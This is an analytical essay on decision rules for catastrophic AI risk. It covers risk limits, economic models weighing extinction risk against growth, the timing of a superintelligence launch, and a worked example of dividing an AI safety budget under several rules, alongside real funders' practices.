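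The result depends on what "without it" means. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. They also point out that if the baseline includes every model already released, each new one can stay within the limit while total risk keeps growing. With a limit of 0.2 percentage points per release, ten releases could add 2 points without any of them exceeding it. The problem is worse if developers count models that their competitors are expected to release. Two companies could each call the marginal risk of a dangerous model zero because the other is about to release one like it.

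But marginal risk is the right measure of what a single decision changes. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one does little good. Expected-value reasoning also compares each option with what would happen otherwise. The solution is to also measure the total increase in risk since a fixed date, and to make someone responsible for limiting it. A regulator could do this more easily than a company, because no company controls how much risk the others add.

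### Limits that add up across developers

If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If ten developers each comply with a 1% risk limit and their risks are independent, the public faces a total risk of almost 10%. If the 1% limit applies to each year, the total risk over ten years is about 63%. To keep the total for one period at 1%, each developer's limit would have to be about 0.1%.

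These figures assume that the developers' failures are unrelated. If they all use the same flawed safety method, they might fail together or not at all, and the total could be close to 1%. The true total is probably in between, but nobody knows where.

Regulators can set a limit on total risk and divide it up. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for harm from debris, toxic gas and blast. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. For AI, a regulator would also have to divide the total among companies and revise their shares whenever a new company entered the market. Equal shares would be simple, but they could waste money if some companies can reduce risk much more cheaply than others.

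### A halt by one developer

Suppose two developers are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerously powerful AI system. The careful one would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were first, and its rival a 6% chance, so the total risk is 4%. If the careful developer stops because its limit is 1%, the rival will certainly be first, and the total risk rises to 6%. But if the rival then feels less pressure to hurry and its risk falls to 3%, the total falls to 3%. The limit requires the careful developer to stop in both cases because it applies only to that developer's own 2% risk.

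Someone maximizing expected value would estimate how the rival will react and stop only if total risk falls by enough to outweigh what is lost by stopping. This is better in principle, but any developer can claim that its rivals are more reckless, and it may sincerely believe this and be wrong.

The value of committing to a limit depends on how often developers make this mistake. Suppose that when a developer's estimates exceed its limit, going ahead would actually reduce the total risk by one percentage point in one case out of five and increase it by one point in the other four. A developer with perfect judgment should make exceptions. One that always goes ahead adds an average of 0.6 percentage points of risk compared with always stopping. A developer that recognizes every genuine exception does better than the strict rule only if it wrongly goes ahead in fewer than a quarter of the cases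 where it should stop.

A promise to stop is more useful if rivals make the same promise, because then nobody falls behind by keeping it. This is one reason the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want an international effort rather than a pause by a single company. A government can also make a limit binding, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy when it becomes inconvenient.

### Trading extinction risk for economic growth

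A fixed limit still needs a number. The economist Charles Jones derives one from the benefits of AI instead of copying it from another industry. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, imagines that society can use advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person then grows from c₀ to

c = c₀e^(gT),

and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk happen at once, and that survivors then consume c forever. If being dead has a utility of zero, the best T is the one that maximizes e^(−δT) × u(c).

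One more year of AI raises consumption by g but risks everything with probability δ. If it is worth starting at all, the best time to stop is when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c).

Here u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption, so v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, standard estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is now about 6. AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year is worth starting only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

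How long to continue depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer. Jones uses the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

or ū + ln(c) if γ = 1. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become. With today's consumption set to 1 and γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1. If the yearly risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should stop when 7c − 1 = 10, which means when c reaches 1.57. These are the results for three values of γ:

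| γ | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right. When γ = 1, doubling the yearly risk reduces the acceptable total risk from 33% to zero. Jones says the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so neither result is a forecast. But they show that someone using a standard economic formula could accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and reject almost any such gamble after a modest change to the formula.

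### Longer lives and future people

In Jones's second model, AI brings a single risk of extinction when people first adopt it. Let U₀ be the total expected utility without AI, and U₁ the total with AI if it goes well. Using AI is worthwhile if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

Both totals include everyone alive at each future date, including people not yet born. For γ = 2, ignoring the size of today's population,

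U = 7/r − 1/(r + g),

where r is the rate at which the planner discounts future utility, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. Jones starts with r = 2%, half of which is the death rate. Without AI, growth is 2% a year, so U₀ = 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, U₁ is about 341.7, which makes the highest acceptable risk 4.9%. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, U₁ would be only 350, and the acceptable risk 7.1%.

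The answer changes if AI also helps people live longer. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces r to 1.5% and raises U₁ to about 458 with 10% growth. The acceptable risk is then 29%. Jones gives these results:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
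| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

People who are already rich gain little from more money but still gain a lot from more years of life. Extinction also takes away years of life, so longer lives can compensate for a much larger risk of extinction than higher incomes can.

This assumes that the death rate would stay at 1% forever without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it as soon as AI would, U₀ would rise to about 438, and the acceptable risk for γ = 2 and 10% growth would fall from 29% to about 4.3%. The large figures therefore depend on AI being the only way to get those extra years.

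Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering r by 1.45 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate, because extinction is now a greater loss. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The birth rate is fixed in this model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and r falls almost to zero. Jones also gives an example without endless population growth, where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%.

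Jones notes that the models omit the option of waiting until AI is safer. They also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so anyone who gives extra weight to preventing extinction should accept less risk than these tables suggest.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop advanced AI and considers how much they should pay to make it safer. If they spend a share x of their income on this every year for ten years, the risk of extinction at the end is

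δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can eliminate, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the main example, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable risk, which makes α about 6.9. The example values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. The share is this large because avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million, and US GDP per person is only about $85,000. If δ₀ is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. By the same formula, no spending is worthwhile if δ₀ is below about 0.24%.

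In Jones's model, spending 15.8% of GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Meeting a limit of 0.6% would require 23% of GDP, and no amount of spending could meet a limit of 0.4%. Someone who maximizes expected utility would accept the remaining 0.67% because reducing it further costs too much. Someone with a strict limit of 0.4% would have to stop the technology, but the model doesn't include that option.

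The effectiveness of spending is the least certain number, since nobody knows how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk. Jones repeated the calculation with many random combinations of assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged more than 8% and was at least 1% in most cases. The main exceptions were cases that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the value of the distant future.

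### Launching superintelligence now or later

Nick Bostrom's early work gave enormous weight to future people, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People now have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence cured aging and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, increases life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

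(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x is below about 97%. If successful AI would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. Discounting future years at 3% a year also matters a great deal. By my calculation from the same assumptions, it reduces the 97% to about 44%.

Never launching isn't the only alternative, because safety research could reduce the risk while people wait. Let P be the current chance that a launch kills everyone, k the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m the yearly chance of dying from other causes, now about 1 in 40. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile roughly as long as

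kP > m(1 − P).

The left side is how much safer a launch becomes in a year. The right side is the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch risks follow from its assumptions without discounting:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
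|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

How much risk to accept therefore depends on how quickly the risk is falling. A 19% risk is worth accepting if another year would reduce it only to 17%, but not if another year would halve it. By this model's standards, a fixed limit such as 5% would mean launching too early in the last row and waiting too long in the first two.

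Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the actual system to study. In one version of his model, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for a while after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts about 1.3 years. So in many cases he favors reaching this stage quickly and then pausing before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The plan also depends on developers being able to pause when competition may be most intense.

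In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusions are narrower than this reading suggests, because he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In the paper's online discussion, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance.

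Including future people greatly lowers the risk at which to launch. Individual deaths from old age don't end humanity, so m becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, a successful launch would eliminate it, and safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10% a year. Ignoring the small loss from delay itself, the time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%, compared with 19% when only people alive today count. Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years instead of nine, and many people alive today would die before the launch.

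## One AI safety budget under five decision rules

Few people will ever choose when to launch a superintelligence, but many funders have to choose which AI safety work to pay for. Suppose a funder can spend its budget on one of three options:

- A is alignment research.
- B is work on institutions that would spread power widely after advanced AI arrives.
- C is a campaign for strict central control of AI development.

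All the numbers in this example are illustrative. They show how the rules behave and say nothing about what such projects would really achieve.

A catastrophe is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. If there is no catastrophe, the funder expects the future to be worth 0.60 with alignment research, 0.66 with the institutions, and 0.50 with central control, because an authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI could also abuse its power. The funder doesn't know how dangerous AI is, so it uses three models, which give these probabilities of avoiding catastrophe:

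| Option | Pessimistic model | Middle model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Institutions | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Central control | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Multiplying each probability by the value of a future without catastrophe gives the expected values:

| Option | Pessimistic model | Middle model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.300 | 0.504 | 0.576 |
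| Institutions | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.627 |
| Central control | 0.350 | 0.440 | 0.485 |

### What each rule chooses

| Rule | Models used | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Middle | Institutions |
| Highest probability of avoiding catastrophe | Middle | Central control |
| Highest expected value with at most a 17% chance of catastrophe | Middle | Alignment research |
| Robust satisficing: an expected value of at least 0.35 in as many models as possible | All three | Central control |
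| Smallest maximum regret | All three | Alignment research |

Futures without catastrophe are 10% better with the institutions, so alignment research has the higher expected value only if its chance of avoiding catastrophe is more than 10% higher in relative terms. This is the break-even condition for Bostrom's rule, applied to two projects. The chance is about 5% higher with research in the middle model and 1% higher in the optimistic one, but 25% higher in the pessimistic one.

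Central control faces a harder test, because its chance of avoiding catastrophe must be 32% higher than the institutions' chance. It passes in the pessimistic model, where its chance is 75% higher. In the middle model it couldn't pass even if it eliminated all risk, because a guaranteed 0.50 is less than the institutions' 0.528. Someone maximizing the probability of avoiding catastrophe would choose central control in all three models.

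Under the 17% limit, the funder rejects the institutions, which leave a 20% chance of catastrophe in the middle model. Alignment research leaves a 16% chance and central control 12%, so both meet the limit, and research has the higher expected value of the two.

To find the smallest maximum regret, subtract each option's expected value from the best one in the same model:

| Option | Pessimistic model | Middle model | Optimistic model | Largest regret |
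|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Institutions | 0.086 | 0 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Central control | 0 | 0.088 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Alignment research wins on this measure because it is close to the best option in every model, although it isn't the best in any of them.

That advantage depends partly on central control being available. If central control is politically impossible, alignment research becomes the best option in the pessimistic model, and the institutions' regret there falls from 0.086 to 0.036. The largest regret for research is still 0.051, so the funder switches to the institutions, even though it would not have chosen central control anyway.

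### Moving the lines

Small changes to the limit on catastrophe also change the choice. In the middle model:

| Highest chance of catastrophe allowed | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 12% | No option passes |
| 12% to just under 16% | Central control |
| 16% to just under 20% | Alignment research |
| 20% or more | Institutions |

A 15% limit therefore allows only central control, while a 20% limit also allows the institutions. The projects are the same in both cases, and someone choosing a round number could easily have picked either limit.

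The choice of model matters just as much. With the limit at 17%, every option passes in the optimistic model and the funder chooses the institutions. None passes in the pessimistic model, where even central control leaves a 30% risk. If the funder averages the models' risks with equal weight, the risk is 23% for alignment research, 28% for the institutions and 15% for central control, so only central control passes.

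When no option meets a risk limit, a regulator can refuse to license a dangerous AI system, but a funder who rejects every safety project still faces the risk that would exist without its money. A risk limit for funders therefore needs a second rule for when no option meets it, such as choosing the option with the lowest risk.

Robust satisficing is even more sensitive to where the line is:

| Expected value required | Option acceptable in the most models |
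|---|---|
| Up to 0.264 | All three tie |
| Above 0.264, up to 0.300 | Alignment research and central control tie |
| Above 0.300, up to 0.350 | Central control |
| Above 0.350, up to 0.440 | All three tie |
| Above 0.440, up to 0.504 | Alignment research and institutions tie |
| Above 0.504, up to 0.528 | Institutions |
| Above 0.528, up to 0.576 | Alignment research and institutions tie |
| Above 0.576, up to 0.627 | Institutions |

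Central control wins at 0.35, but all three options tie at 0.36. At 0.45, alignment research and the institutions tie because each is acceptable in two models. Ties are common because the funder counts only three models. Adding models would break some ties, but the funder would have to decide how many of the new ones should be pessimistic. That choice would affect the ranking, much as water planners' rankings depend on how many of the futures they consider are dry.

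A fixed requirement can also make the choice depend on facts that affect every option equally. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) lists 18 premises that one influential argument for prioritizing existential risk may need, including that aligned AI would keep later risks very low. Suppose that premise is slightly too hopeful, and later catastrophes will destroy a tenth of the future's expected value whichever option the funder chooses. All nine expected values fall by a tenth, so their order stays the same. But central control now scores 0.315 in the pessimistic model, below the required 0.35, so it ties with two other options instead of winning.

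### How likely is the pessimistic model?

Someone who maximizes expected value across all three models has no line to draw, but has to say how likely each model is. Let w be the weight on the pessimistic model, and split the rest equally between the other two. The expected values are

- 0.300w + 0.5400(1 − w) for alignment research,
- 0.264w + 0.5775(1 − w) for the institutions,
- 0.350w + 0.4625(1 − w) for central control.

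The institutions are the best option if w, the probability of the pessimistic model, is below about 51%. Alignment research is best from there to about 61%, and central control is best above that. Funders who put w at 10% and 45% should therefore both fund the institutions, while a funder who puts it at 65% should fund central control.

These calculations assume that the future is worth as much after a narrow escape as after an easy one. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a surviving future achieves 19% of the best feasible value. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and a surviving future achieves 1%. Anyone who actually prevents a catastrophe is then 95% likely to be in the badly run world, so preventing it is worth about a fifth of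 what the averages imply.

The same correlation would make the funder less cautious. If futures without catastrophe are worth half as much in the pessimistic model, the funder switches from the institutions to alignment research when the probability of that model reaches 68% rather than 51%, and to central control at 76% rather than 61%. MacAskill also mentions a possible correlation in the opposite direction. If the same hardware can do far more than it does now, AI could become dangerous sooner, but a good future could also contain more value.

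### Which estimate to improve

Suppose the funder gives each model a weight of one third. The institutions have an expected value of 0.473, compared with 0.460 for alignment research and 0.425 for central control. If the funder could find out which model was right before choosing, it would get 0.350, 0.528 or 0.627, depending on the model, for an average of 0.502. Knowing the right model would therefore raise the expected value by about 0.029, more than twice the institutions' lead over alignment research.

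All of that comes from learning whether the pessimistic model is right. The institutions are the best option under both the middle and optimistic models, so a study that could only distinguish between those two would have no value to this funder, however accurate it was.

The other estimate worth improving is how much good the institutions would do. Suppose a future with them is equally likely to be worth 0.56 or 0.76, instead of 0.66 for certain. Finding out which would also be worth about 0.029, because the funder would switch to alignment research if it was 0.56. If the only possibilities were 0.65 and 0.67, finding out wouldn't change the decision, because the funder would choose the institutions at any value above about 0.64.

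Other rules make different research worth paying for. Neither study would help someone maximizing the chance of avoiding catastrophe, since central control gives the highest chance in every model. A funder using the middle model and a 17% limit most needs to know whether the risk with alignment research is really 16% or closer to 18%, but nobody can currently measure AI risk that precisely.

Even comparisons within technical research are difficult. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 experts about 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure. They say one obstacle to progress is uncertainty about which areas reduce risk most per extra dollar.

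### Dividing the budget

So far the funder has had to put everything into one option. Whether it should divide the money depends on how quickly each option's returns diminish. To work this out, suppose that without the budget, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the middle model would be 0.80 and the value of a future without one would be 0.60, for an expected value of 0.480. Alignment research then improves only the chance, by 0.04, and the institutions improve only the value, by 0.06. Central control, with an expected value of 0.440, would be worse than spending nothing.

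If returns don't diminish, the funder should give everything to the institutions. Now suppose that each option's effect grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money achieves half of the full effect. If research gets a share a and the institutions get the remaining share b, the expected value is

(0.80 + 0.04√a) × (0.60 + 0.06√b).

This is highest when about 22% goes to research and 78% to the institutions. At that point, moving a dollar in either direction would do no good. The same calculation for the other models, with starting chances of 0.40 and 0.95, gives:

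| Model | Share for alignment research | Share for institutions | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 82% | 18% | 0.307 |
| Middle | 22% | 78% | 0.535 |
| Optimistic | 1% | 99% | 0.627 |
| Equal weight on all three | 34% | 66% | 0.484 |

With equal weights, dividing the money is better than giving it all to the institutions, which would score 0.473. But dividing it doesn't protect the funder in the pessimistic model, where central control still scores 0.350.

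If returns follow a square root, the first dollar to any option is extremely productive, so every option should get at least a small grant. But real projects may need a minimum amount before they achieve anything. Central control is probably like this, because controls covering half of the world's AI developers might move dangerous work to the other half. Funding both central control and the institutions could also mean paying one group to concentrate power and another to spread it.

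A limit on catastrophe reduces expected value much less when the funder can divide the budget. When the funder had to choose one option in the middle model, the 17% limit reduced expected value from 0.528 to 0.504. If it can divide the money, it meets the limit by giving about 56% to research and 44% to the institutions, and expected value falls only from 0.535 to 0.531. A 16% limit would require giving everything to research. At 15%, only central control would meet the limit, and expected value would fall much further, to 0.440.

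### How funders divide real money

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, has tried to balance its spending in roughly this way. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that it has historically moved money between causes until an extra dollar would do about the same amount of good in each. Its AI program has no single theory of how to make AI go well. It spreads its funding across different approaches and supports work that seems "robustly good across many different futures", which sounds closer to robust satisficing, although Berger doesn't set a formal target.

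Berger also describes a weakness of thinking only about the next dollar. Many of the funder's best grants became possible only after its staff had found a founder or helped create an organization. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and the program now takes around 100 at a time. Someone calculating the return on an extra dollar in 2019 could easily have missed most of the benefit, which came from the program's later growth.

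Money may not be the scarcest resource. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably over $1 billion in 2026, but names staff time as the main constraint. If the institutions take three times as much staff time per dollar as alignment research, a funder short of staff should compare the good done per staff hour, which could reverse the ranking. One of Coefficient Giving's teams plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others hedge across timelines. This resembles reserving part of the budget for one model.

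The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a more mathematical approach. Evaluators state how valuable each additional dollar to an applicant would be, and the donor, Jaan Tallinn, states how valuable it would be to let each evaluator direct each additional dollar. Software then uses these valuations to recommend grants. The calculation therefore accounts for diminishing returns.

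The Survival and Flourishing Fund also sets aside money for particular goals. For 2026, it planned $10–20 million for its main track and $2–4 million for a "Freedom Track" on avoiding concentrations of authority, which is close to the institutions in the example. Such plans are a poor guide to how the money is spent. In 2025, the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended almost $14 million in grants, against a planned $2–4 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million. Evaluators often supported projects outside their track.

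Smaller donors have less reason to divide their money. Returns diminish as total spending by all funders grows, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s best guesses for 2026 funding add up to about $1.8 billion, with some double counting. More than half of that comes from one organization. In the middle model, if other funders had already split the example's budget equally, the next dollar would do almost twice as much good spent on the institutions as on research. A donor with $10,000 should then give it all to the institutions, because such a small gift wouldn't noticeably change the returns.

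### Whether improving the future is as promising as protecting it

The example assumes that a future without catastrophe would already achieve 60% of the best feasible value, whereas MacAskill uses 10% as an illustration. If the figure were 10% and the institutions still added 0.06 to it, their expected value in the middle model would be 0.128, compared with 0.084 for alignment research. Even in the pessimistic model, the institutions would have the higher expected value, at 0.064 compared with 0.050.

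They might not add that much, though. MacAskill guesses that the problem of mediocre futures is about 100 times as large as the problem of survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Together, these guesses favor work on better futures by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He concludes only that the two are at least in "the same ballpark", and he calls the difficulty of making progress the least certain of the three guesses. A company can pay for alignment research by itself, but new institutions usually need governments to agree. They may also take too long to build if advanced AI is only a year or two away.

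Others doubt that we know what to aim for. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) hosted a debate on whether an extra person or dollar should go to preventing extinction or to improving futures in which we survive. Several participants thought that improving the future was more important but harder to do. Tremlett added that visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable had he lived a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. This gives the funder a reason to widen the range around 0.66, and to include values below 0.60 in case the institutions do harm.

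The two goals also overlap. One contributor to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* objected that few projects predictably serve one and not the other. Another pointed out that the debate counted only the end of all intelligent life from Earth as extinction, so most work against AI takeover fell under improving the future. The funder in the example doesn't have to classify projects this way, because every option has both a probability and a value. A project that raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 0.82 and the value of the future to 0.65 would have an expected value of 0.533 in the middle model, higher than any of the three original options.
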